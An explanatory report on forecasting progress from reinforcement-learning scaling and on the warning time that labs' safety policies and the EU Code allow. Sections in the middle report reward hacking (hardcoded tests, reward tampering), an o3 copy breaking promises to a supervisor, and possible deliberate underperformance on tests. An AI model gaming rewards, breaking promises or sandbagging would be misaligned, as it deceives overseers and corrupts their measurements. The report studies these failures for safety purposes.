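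Suppose a developer trains a model on three equally large groups of tasks. The score on each group follows the saturating curve from 0 to 1 with a steepness B of 2, and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours for the easy group, 10,000 for the medium group and 100,000 for the hard group. The last column adds a fourth group with a halfway point of 1,000,000. All the numbers are illustrative.

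| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average of three groups | Average of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.87 |

Between 1,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, the average score of the three groups rises by 0.33 with each tenfold increase in compute and stays within about 1.3 percentage points of a straight line. No single group improves in a straight line, but as one levels off, the next contributes most of the gain. After 100,000 GPU-hours there is no further group to do this, so the next tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.17. The straight line would have predicted an impossible score of 1.16.

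Including the fourth group lowers the starting average, because the model cannot yet do those tasks, but the average keeps rising steadily up to a million GPU-hours. The rate of increase depends on how far apart the groups' halfway points are. If the fourth group's were at ten million hours instead of one million, each tenfold increase in compute after 100,000 hours would add only half as much. Extending a log-linear trend therefore assumes that developers will keep finding harder tasks, spaced about as evenly as the earlier ones.

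The average also hides the results on hard tasks, which matter most for early warning. At 10,000 hours the model scores 50% overall but 1% on the hard tasks. Fitting a saturating curve to the average doesn't reveal this gap. A curve with a B of about 0.69 passes through the first three averages, even though every group has a B of 2. A gentle slope may therefore come from a mixture of difficulties rather than slow learning.

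Real task groups are less independent than these. Training on easy tasks may improve performance on harder ones, and each new group takes compute away from the others.

### Do new environments restart progress?

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on a large, varied collection of problems. They built 400 environments, each with one program that generates an unlimited number of problems and another that checks the answers. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a program can create a calculus problem by differentiating a function and asking the model to integrate the result.

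Training the model on new environments raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points, using more than three times as much compute. A forecast of a plateau would have been about right for continued training on the old tasks, but it would have missed the gains from the new environments.

The environments also adjust their difficulty. In the sorting environment, the model begins with short lists, and the program adds longer lists each time the model solves at least 90% of the current hardest problems. When Zeng and colleagues fixed the difficulty, the model either ran out of useful problems early or learned inefficiently. But adaptive difficulty makes the training curve harder to interpret, because accuracy can stay level while the problems get harder. A forecaster would need to track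 the difficulty level or test the model on a fixed set of problems.

To study the number of environments separately, Zeng and colleagues set 50 aside for testing and trained models on collections of up to 256 drawn from the rest. Larger collections consistently produced better scores on the 50 unseen environments. These were all puzzles with answers that a program could check, and the models had at most seven billion parameters.

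*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) found a similar effect on much longer tasks. In each environment, an agent builds a complete software project from a written specification, and the original project's tests score the result. A model with 35 billion parameters scored 23.8% on a benchmark of similar tasks before training, 36.5% after training on 3,000 environments and 46.4% after training on 5,577. The gain per thousand environments fell slightly, from about 4.2 points over the first 3,000 to about 3.8 after that, although the paper describes the gains as more pronounced beyond 3,000. There was no sign of a plateau. The model learned by imitating a stronger model's attempts rather than through RL, so the experiment supports using more environments but doesn't show how an RL curve would respond.

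Results can also depend on whether each task spans several environments. *CrossEnv* (2026) compared RL on multi-environment tasks with RL on single-environment tasks, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The multi-environment tasks led to better results on the planning benchmark DeepPlanning, Claw-Eval and τ²-bench, but on τ²-bench they only brought the model back to its score before fine-tuning.

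### How many tasks does a large run need?

Demand for tasks has grown with RL compute. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. It also reports that the RL run for Beam, a model Reflection AI released in October 2026, used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or some 7.1 million GPU-hours, and generated more than 100 million attempts.

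If a run of 100 million attempts makes 16 attempts each time it uses a problem, it will use problems 6.25 million times, counting repeats. Repeating each problem 25 times, which did no noticeable harm in Tan and colleagues' tests, would require about 250,000 different problems. Repeating each one 100 times would require only about 62,500, but their model overfitted at that level. These limits come from mathematics problems and may differ for long tasks.

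Lambert says that RL for AI agents now uses around a million environments. Such counts are hard to compare because developers define "environment" differently. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 147 environments containing 2.2 million tasks, whereas *From Repositories to Training Environments* counts each software project as an environment. Task counts can also be misleading. In *Avalon-M1*, 22 science and education environments supply about 85% of the tasks, while the 48 software environments supply only 4%. To keep the environments with the most tasks from dominating, the training system picks an environment first and then a task within it.

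That system also favours environments where the model's score is changing fastest, and shifts to others as scores level off. The engineers added some environments partway through the run, as these became available. The average training reward therefore covers different mixtures of tasks at different times, so it cannot be extrapolated like the reward curve of a run with a fixed set of environments.

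Many available tasks are too hard to be useful at the start of training. One experiment in *Maco-RL* (2026) began with 3,096 tasks that involved adding features to software. The model failed all eight trial attempts on 83% of them, which left 537 tasks with at least one success. The model may have been able to solve some of the others occasionally, since a task that it solves 2% of the time has an 85% chance of eight failures in a row. Still, counting all 3,096 as training material would have overestimated how much the model could learn at first.

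### What do new tasks cost?

Question-and-answer problems are fairly cheap. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build, or about $1.34 and 1.2 GPU-hours per problem. Building it took more GPU-hours than Khatri and colleagues' largest RL run, although it can be used for many runs. In a comparison with matching training set-ups, the 400 generated environments produced a gain about two points larger than DeepMath-103K did. Experts had to program the environments, but each can then produce new problems without further collection costs.

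Software environments require more work because each needs a computer with the right programs installed and a reliable set of tests. *From Repositories to Training Environments* automated this work with Alibaba's large model Qwen3.8-Max. The model turns a public software project into a task and revises it for up to 12 rounds. After each revision, a program checks that the reference solution passes every test and that an empty workspace fails. It then measures the size of the project and how strongly its parts depend on one another. Because none of this requires an agent to attempt the task, the method could produce 10,159 environments in 17 areas of software. Qwen3.8-Max then attempted each task five times, but only 5,577 environments yielded attempts good enough to use for training.

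Developers can also turn existing tasks into harder ones. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) did so partly by adding steps that depend on earlier work. The changes cut the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 86.67% to 28.57% on one benchmark, and success rates fell in all 18 comparisons of models and benchmarks. Models trained on attempts at the harder tasks did better than models trained on attempts at the originals. In the three-group illustration, making tasks harder in this way would amount to creating a fourth group from the first three.

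A longer version of a familiar task doesn't necessarily teach new subject matter, so these methods may extend progress in office work or programming but not elsewhere. But since models now build many of the tasks, the supply may grow faster as models improve. A forecast based on today's tasks would miss that growth.

### Rewards for work without an answer key

Many valuable tasks have no answer that a simple program can check. A medical explanation or a research plan, for example, can be good or wrong in many ways. Developers have tried to extend RL to such tasks by changing the source of the reward.

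One method has a second language model grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for advising emergency care, three for asking about other symptoms and two for avoiding jargon. If the grader decides that an answer meets only the first and last criteria, the reward is 7 out of 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training with rubric rewards improved results on HealthBench by up to about 30% in relative terms over rewards based on a single overall rating.

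A learned verifier is a model trained to judge whether an answer, or each step towards it, is correct. Wilhelm and Kao used one with seven billion parameters to score the steps of mathematics solutions. The best model trained this way answered 71.4% of problems from two benchmarks correctly, compared with 70.8% for the best model rewarded only for correct final answers. The difference is three problems out of 500, so the more expensive verifier had no clear advantage on tasks where checking final answers already worked.

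A model can also generate its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to invent programming puzzles and solve them, checking the answers by running code. The reward for inventing a puzzle was zero if the model always or never solved it, and otherwise rose as the model's success rate fell. Trained without outside problems, a seven-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 10.2 points across programming and mathematics benchmarks.

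Rubrics extend RL the furthest beyond automatic checks, because a person or model can write criteria for almost any kind of work. Learned verifiers can also extend it where there are examples of good and bad work to train them on, but they may be unreliable on unfamiliar answers. Self-generated tasks provide more training material but still need a check, which in *Absolute Zero* was a program.

These rewards also make curves harder to compare. An average rubric score of 0.7 could mean that every answer meets most of the criteria, or that 70% of answers meet all of them and the rest meet none. If the developer rewrites the rubric or replaces the grader, the score can jump even if the model hasn't changed. Forecasts across such a change need a common test, scored the same way before and after.

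### When the score rises but ability does not

A reward only approximates what the developer wants, and RL puts pressure on every difference between the two. Researchers first measured this with reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its verdicts, then used RL to train a language model to score well with a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score followed

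R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where R is the improvement over the starting model and α and β are fitted constants. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). The improvement falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the starting model. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, the gold score peaks at a distance of 10.3 and the improvement is gone by 28. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, which makes the decline predictable in principle. But fitting α and β requires gold scores, and a forecaster who had only the proxy's scores would see steady progress.

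Automatic checks avoid some of the errors of reward models, but they can have loopholes. Current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, according to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. For example, they hardcode test cases by writing programs that store the expected outputs instead of calculating them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes models trained in four environments with deliberate flaws, including one where the model could tamper with its reward and another where it evaluated itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

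A simple formula shows the effect on a curve. If a model truly solves a share R of the tasks and cheats its way past the check on a share h of the others, its measured score is

M = R + (1 − R) · h

Suppose R stays at 50% throughout training while h rises from zero to 20% and then to 60%. The measured score climbs from 50% to 60% and then 80%, although the model has learned only to cheat. A held-out validation set that uses the same check won't reveal the problem, because the trick works there too. When engineers fix the loophole, the score falls back to 50%, which could look like a failed run or a lost ability. Developers can detect the cheating by having people or a different, stricter check rescore a sample of attempts at several points in training.

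When the model sets its own reward, the curve may carry almost no information. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project in which a two-billion-parameter model rated each of its answers from 0 to 9 and trained on those ratings. The 60 runs started with the same model and the same prompts in the same order, but used different random seeds and one of two rating questions. The resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, and one wrote that its answer was complete and deserved full marks.

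A model's reward can also rise without cheating while its results become less useful. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, the idea-generating model converged on simple ideas, and 119 of the 128 ideas sampled late in training were versions of just two.

### Do models learn to aim at the grader?

A cheating model may have learned one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any notion of being graded. A reward-seeking model has the more general habit of working out what the grader will reward and doing that, even if users or developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that shares their aims, so developers can't use the training curve to distinguish the two.

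Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They take two copies of a model and train each on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite style. The other learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

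grader gap = (share of outputs in the style when the grader prefers it) − (share in the style when the users prefer it)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. Stating that preference in the prompt would be a less reliable test, because a capable model might treat the statement as false or detect that it is being tested.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during one RL run without safety training. The average gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late copies. The gap changed much less when they compared other authorities, such as users and developers, with each other, so the model had not simply become more obedient.

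The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a test with higher stakes than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
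|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy broke its promise about 87% of the time even before reading any of the invented documents. Its honesty under the second belief therefore depended on expecting honesty to score well. A tester who saw only the 9% figure would have little basis for predicting how the model would behave under another grader.

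To check their method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat. Its gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap changed much less for a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, which matched the other group's view that this model had learned to cheat less strongly.

The trend in o3 comes from a single run, and its strength varied by task. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to say why, but the result suggests that RL on verifiable rewards does not always produce reward-seeking.

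A reward-seeker's test results may depend on what it predicts the testers want, which could distort forecasts of dangerous abilities. If it expected testers to reward a weak performance on a hacking test, it might do badly on purpose, and a curve fitted to those scores would be too low. The experiments on o3 measured coding style and honesty, so they don't show that this happens.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

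Adding environments keeps a capability curve rising, but it may also make reward-seeking more likely. A habit can spread through RL even if nothing rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a very small simulated model trained with GRPO. The researchers gave some actions an extra trait, but rewarded actions only for their quality. The trait spread during training when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones. It could not spread if no action had it initially. The paper describes these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its association with reproductive success.

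*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when reward-seeking would spread in this way. In each attempt, the model being trained either reasons about the grader or relies on a skill specific to the environment. Both approaches can eventually earn full reward, and each improves faster the more it is used. Training increases the use of whichever approach currently earns more reward.

In a single environment, the skill specific to that environment may improve quickly enough to stay more common than reward-seeking, or thinking about the grader. With many environments, each specific skill gets practice mainly in its own environment, while reward-seeking may help, and so be strengthened, in all of them. In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still become dominant if there were more environments. The number of environments needed rose as a power of its initial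 rarity.

This result holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as specific skills do. The toy model also assumes that when an AI gets better at a task without thinking about the grader, the improvement doesn't help when it does think about the grader. The toy model's author calls this assumption probably quite unrealistic. General reasoning skills also carry over between environments, so training on varied environments could strengthen those instead. One reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably generalises well too.

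Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers, who also include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several RL set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. With compute fixed, each added environment leaves fewer attempts for the others, so the model gets less practice at any skill that works in only one environment.

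If the prediction is right, a developer who adds environments to avoid a plateau may also make the resulting scores harder to trust. *Physics of RL* proposes testing the prediction directly by training copies of one model on different numbers of environments and measuring how common reward-seeking must be at the start for it to dominate at the end. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking saved copies of a model for reward-seeking both during training and after release.

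## How much warning could a forecast give?

A forecast's warning time is the time between the day someone can first make the forecast and the day a model crosses the threshold. It has to be long enough to test the model and build safeguards. Anthropic wrote its first rules on the subject in 2023, when most training compute went to pretraining. The growth of RL has made such rules hard to apply.

### Anthropic's changing rules

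In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to pause training or delay a release if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safeguards. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Before each training run, staff would make an internal, non-binding forecast of the new model's abilities, including the chance that it would reach the next level of danger.

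Effective compute is roughly the compute a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in technique. If better data makes a model as good as one trained the old way with four times the compute, effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the developer used no extra chips. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as the loss on test text. With the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found, a fourfold increase lowers the loss by about 7%.

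Loss is a poor guide to gains from RL, because RL trains a model to earn rewards rather than to predict text. Raw compute is no better. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME took about eight days of RL, which added less than 4% to its training compute. If a developer schedules tests by raw compute or by the quarter, a gain of that size could happen entirely between two tests.

Anthropic also designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute below the level of concern. In the worst case, a model narrowly avoids triggering one test and trains through another fourfold increase before the next, which leaves it a factor of 1.5 short of the level of concern. Effective compute would grow by that factor in three weeks at a rate of tenfold every four months, or in three and a half months at fourfold a year. A single new technique could use up most or all of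 the buffer, since most of those that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly, and the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. According to Anthropic's review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026), one round of tests finished three days late, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might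 become necessary later.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force the following spring required a full assessment when a model's results on automated tests in risky areas had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar post-training improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no metric for the value of these improvements. Testers also had to estimate informally how the model would score in the next round of tests.

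Calendar time is a crude substitute for RL compute. In six months, compute doubles if it grows fourfold a year, but increases more than thirtyfold if it grows tenfold every four months.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). It has no compute trigger or fixed buffer. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

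Forecasts matter more for the new policy's threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company can "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, so doubled progress multiplies it by 81. A danger that appears at four times today's effective compute would then arrive in 3.8 months instead of 7.6.

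On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's rate of progress and the second concerns a single model.

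Another clause depends on forecasting competitors' progress. Anthropic will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence would be hard to get because companies publish so little about their RL.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, listed version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as the current ones. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each kind of risk it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests with an alert level below the level of concern,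 which serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's old buffer. Test results trigger the safeguards under both frameworks, so a forecast mainly helps the company prepare before a result requires them.

Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has also outlined how its safety work fits the EU's rules. Those rules contain a more explicit duty to forecast.

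### The forecasting duty in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act currently covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as Georgetown University's CSET (2025) explains. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

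Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier any of its models has already reached. Each company defines its own tiers. For example, if a company has four tiers for hacking and its models have reached the second, it must estimate when it will have a model in the third. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

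Companies need not use a scaling curve, and Measure 1.1 does not require them to compare old estimates with what happened. A range such as "between three months and three years" is almost impossible to get wrong unless the company attaches a probability to it.

The Code also provides for lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. A company can define these by measures such as time, training compute, inference compute or stage of development, so it could choose to test after every doubling of RL compute. It must reassess its whole framework at least once a year, and sooner if a material change in its methods could make the risks unacceptable. The annual reassessment must take into account how the company expects to develop models over the next 12 months. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it will grow a thousandfold between annual assessments.

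Companies may also draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Averaging four equally good forecasts halves the typical error if their errors are independent. But if all four assume that today's training methods will continue, they will all miss the next breakthrough like reasoning models. The signatories could discuss such forecasts in their taskforce, which the EU's AI Office chairs.

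At its July 2026 meeting, the taskforce discussed clauses in some companies' frameworks that allow them to go further if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The AI Office stressed that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Otherwise, a company could treat a forecast that a competitor is about to cross a threshold as a reason to cross it first.

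### From compute to dates

Suppose a curve predicts that a model will reach the threshold at r times today's RL compute. If P is the number of months that RL compute takes to grow tenfold, then

lead time = P · log10(r)

The table uses the two growth rates from Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, tenfold every four months (P = 4) and fourfold a year (P ≈ 20).

| Compute needed, relative to today | Lead time at tenfold growth every four months | Lead time at fourfold growth a year |
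|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 months | 6 months |
| 2.8 times | 1.8 months | 9 months |
| 4 times | 2.4 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 4 months | 20 months |
| 100 times | 8 months | 40 months |

The second row matches the longest extrapolation that Khatri and colleagues tested, so any longer lead time goes beyond their tests. They also tested forecasts within one run, whereas the lead times here span successive runs, in which the base model and recipe may change.

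Within a run, a fixed number of chips adds compute at a steady rate, so a run that has lasted t days will reach r times its present compute after another t · (r − 1) days. The RL run for Reflection AI's Beam lasted four weeks. If a forecast made after the first week had put a threshold at four times the compute used so far, it would have given three weeks' warning.

Anthropic's delay to its latest frontier model is one example of how long safeguards can take. On 30 November 2026 the company announced a six-week delay, partly to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026)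 describes the decision as a pause in general releases so that safety work can keep up with development.

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full round of testing. Adding the six weeks gives roughly two and a half months, which would use up the whole lead time for a threshold at four times today's compute if compute grows at the faster rate. Anthropic already had safeguards to build on, so a company starting from nothing would probably need longer.

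Better methods shorten the lead time further. If they are worth a tenfold increase in compute each year, as Epoch AI roughly guesses, and compute itself grows fourfold, effective compute grows fortyfold a year. A threshold at four times today's level is then 4.5 months away instead of 12. Epoch AI's range for the yearly gain from methods is 2 to 50 times, which gives lead times from about eight months down to three. This calculation assumes that every improvement is equivalent to more compute, which is wrong if a new method raises the performance ceiling.

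### From errors in the score to errors in the date

A forecaster who knows the growth rate can still get the date wrong by misjudging the score. On a fairly straight stretch of the curve, where each tenfold increase in compute adds b to the score, an error of ΔS in the score shifts the date by

time error ≈ P · ΔS / b

At a score of 0.40, the illustrative curve used earlier (R0 = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours) rises by about 0.23 per tenfold increase in compute. An error of 0.02 in the score shifts the forecast date by about a week and a half if compute grows at the faster rate, and by just under two months at the slower one. Khatri and colleagues treat a margin of 0.02 as noise in a fitted ceiling.

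Near the ceiling, b approaches zero and the time error grows without limit. The next table gives exact solutions of the curve for thresholds at different scores. The last two columns give the time between the earliest and latest dates consistent with an error of 0.02 in either direction.

| Threshold score | Compute needed (GPU-hours) | Range with an error of 0.02 (GPU-hours) | Spread at tenfold growth every four months | Spread at fourfold growth a year |
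|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4,000 | 3,300 to 4,900 | 0.7 months | 3.5 months |
| 0.50 | 12,000 | 9,300 to 16,000 | 0.9 months | 4.7 months |
| 0.55 | 28,000 | 19,000 to 49,000 | 1.7 months | 8.3 months |
| 0.576 | 63,000 | 32,000 to 396,000 | 4.4 months | 22 months |
| 0.59 | 156,000 | 49,000 to never | Unlimited | Unlimited |

For a threshold of 0.576, the range is lopsided, with a lower end about half the central estimate and an upper end more than six times that estimate. Someone preparing safeguards should plan for the lower end, where the model reaches the threshold earlier than the central estimate by about five weeks at the faster growth rate and nearly six months at the slower one. Misjudging the ceiling, A, has a similarly lopsided effect. If A is 0.62 instead of 0.60, the model reaches 0.576 at 34,000 GPU-hours. If A is 0.58, it needs 376,000, and if A is 0.57, it never reaches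 the threshold.

An error of 0.02 is also optimistic for a forecast of a new ability. Van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts with hints had a median error of 4.3 points (0.043), even though the targets were ordinary benchmark scores. At a threshold of 0.40, an error that size would widen the spread from 0.7 to 1.5 months at the faster growth rate, and from 3.5 to 7.6 months at the slower one.

On the steep part of the curve, however, the growth rate of compute affects the warning time more than an error in the predicted score does. A threshold at four times today's compute is 2.4 months away at one growth rate and 12 months away at the other, a much larger difference than a two-point error would cause. A developer knows its own plans for compute, but an outsider usually has to guess them.

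### Safety margins

A safety margin sets the alarm earlier to allow for forecast errors. Suppose the level of concern is a score of 0.55, which the illustrative curve reaches at 28,000 GPU-hours. A sixfold margin in RL compute puts the alarm at about 4,700 GPU-hours, where the model scores about 0.415.

The drawback is false alarms. A model whose ceiling is 0.50 would set off the same alarm but never reach 0.55, so the developer might build safeguards or pause training unnecessarily. Under its first policy, Anthropic would have paused to investigate. It could then have written new tests and resumed training if the old ones proved too cautious.

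A safety margin in compute does not protect against a recipe change that raises the ceiling on scores. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit precision in the final layer of their basic recipe, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. If the level of concern is 0.55, no amount of compute would have reached it under the old recipe, so a forecast would have shown no danger even with a thousandfold margin. An alarm set nine points below the level of concern, at 0.46, would have sounded under either recipe. A margin in score therefore works better, although nobody knows how many points the next change will add.

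A margin of either kind also depends on the model passing through the warning level gradually enough for someone to notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### Tests during training

Developers can test saved copies of a model during a run to measure some of what they would otherwise have to forecast. Anthropic's first policy included such tests, along with some fine-tuning of the unfinished model, because it may lack skills that later training stages would bring out.

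Thorough tests are slow compared with RL runs. A month-long assessment of a copy saved halfway through Beam's four-week run would have ended two weeks after the run did. Developers can therefore use only quick, automated tests unless they are willing to pause the run. Testing at equal intervals of time is safer than testing at every doubling of compute, because the last doubling takes up half the run. In a four-week run, that would leave two weeks without a test.

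A test shows only what the saved copy can do under the test's conditions. It can miss an ability that appears rarely or only with a larger inference budget, and a reward-seeking model might hide an ability on purpose. Testing one model also gives no information about the next, whose training recipe and tasks may differ.

### Training on the dangerous task

Testers can find out more directly what further training could add by taking a copy of the model, training it on the dangerous task itself or a close substitute, and measuring how far it gets. In its first policy, Anthropic placed a model in a higher danger category if it could do certain dangerous things immediately or after further work costing less than 1% as much as its total training. This took into account that someone who stole the model could fine-tune it, and that fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

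Duan's comparison of post-trained models provides some evidence for this approach. In it, a finished RL run predicted the gains in a new run from the same base model better than any measurement of the base model did. A trial run on the dangerous task would give the developer that kind of information before it commits to a much larger run.

The test can take a lot of compute. One per cent of the compute Microsoft AI used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1 would be about 42,000 GPU-hours. Testers also need training tasks and a scoring rule for the dangerous ability. If the test succeeds, they have made a dangerous model that they must protect from theft.

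Even if the test doesn't produce the ability, further training might. R1-Zero's RL used almost four times the 1% allowance, and SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training now takes up more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute. A trial with 1% therefore shows what a thief could do with little compute, but may greatly underestimate what the developer's next run could achieve. A model also can't learn through RL from a task it never solves, so a short trial can fail even if easier practice tasks would have led the model to the ability. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential attackers.

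### Trends across models

The easiest approach is to extend a trend through many finished models, which outsiders can do without access to any training run. METR measured time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the level of concern were a month-long task, or about 160 working hours, models would reach it about nine months after one with a 27-hour horizon. This trend includes the effects of new methods, tasks and environments as long as they keep arriving at the usual rate, so it can stay accurate through changes that would invalidate a forecast from a single RL curve.

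A forecast that extrapolates a trend adapts slowly when the rate of progress changes, as it did when the first reasoning models appeared. The trend also describes average progress on the tasks someone chose to measure, which may not include the dangerous task. It leaves out models that developers use internally but have not released.

People can allow for changes that a fitted line ignores, but their recent forecasts of AI progress have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress. Those who overestimated progress were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. Averaging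 many forecasts would not have corrected an error that most of the forecasters shared. For early warning, underestimating progress is also more dangerous than overestimating it.

### What outsiders would need to see

To check a developer's forecast, an outsider would need to know:

- The date of the forecast, the exact threshold, and the probability of crossing it by a given date. A developer should register these before the run ends, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's programming scores.
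- RL compute at each test, including discarded attempts, and not just a count of training steps.
- The formula, the data used to fit it and the point where the fitted data end. Without these, an outsider cannot tell whether another curve would have fitted equally well and given a different date.
- Every change to the base model, the recipe, the tasks or the scoring rule during the period, along with restarts and failed runs.
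- The number of attempts and the inference budget in each test, and the results of a separate check for cheating.
- The planned growth in RL compute, which turns the curve into a date.

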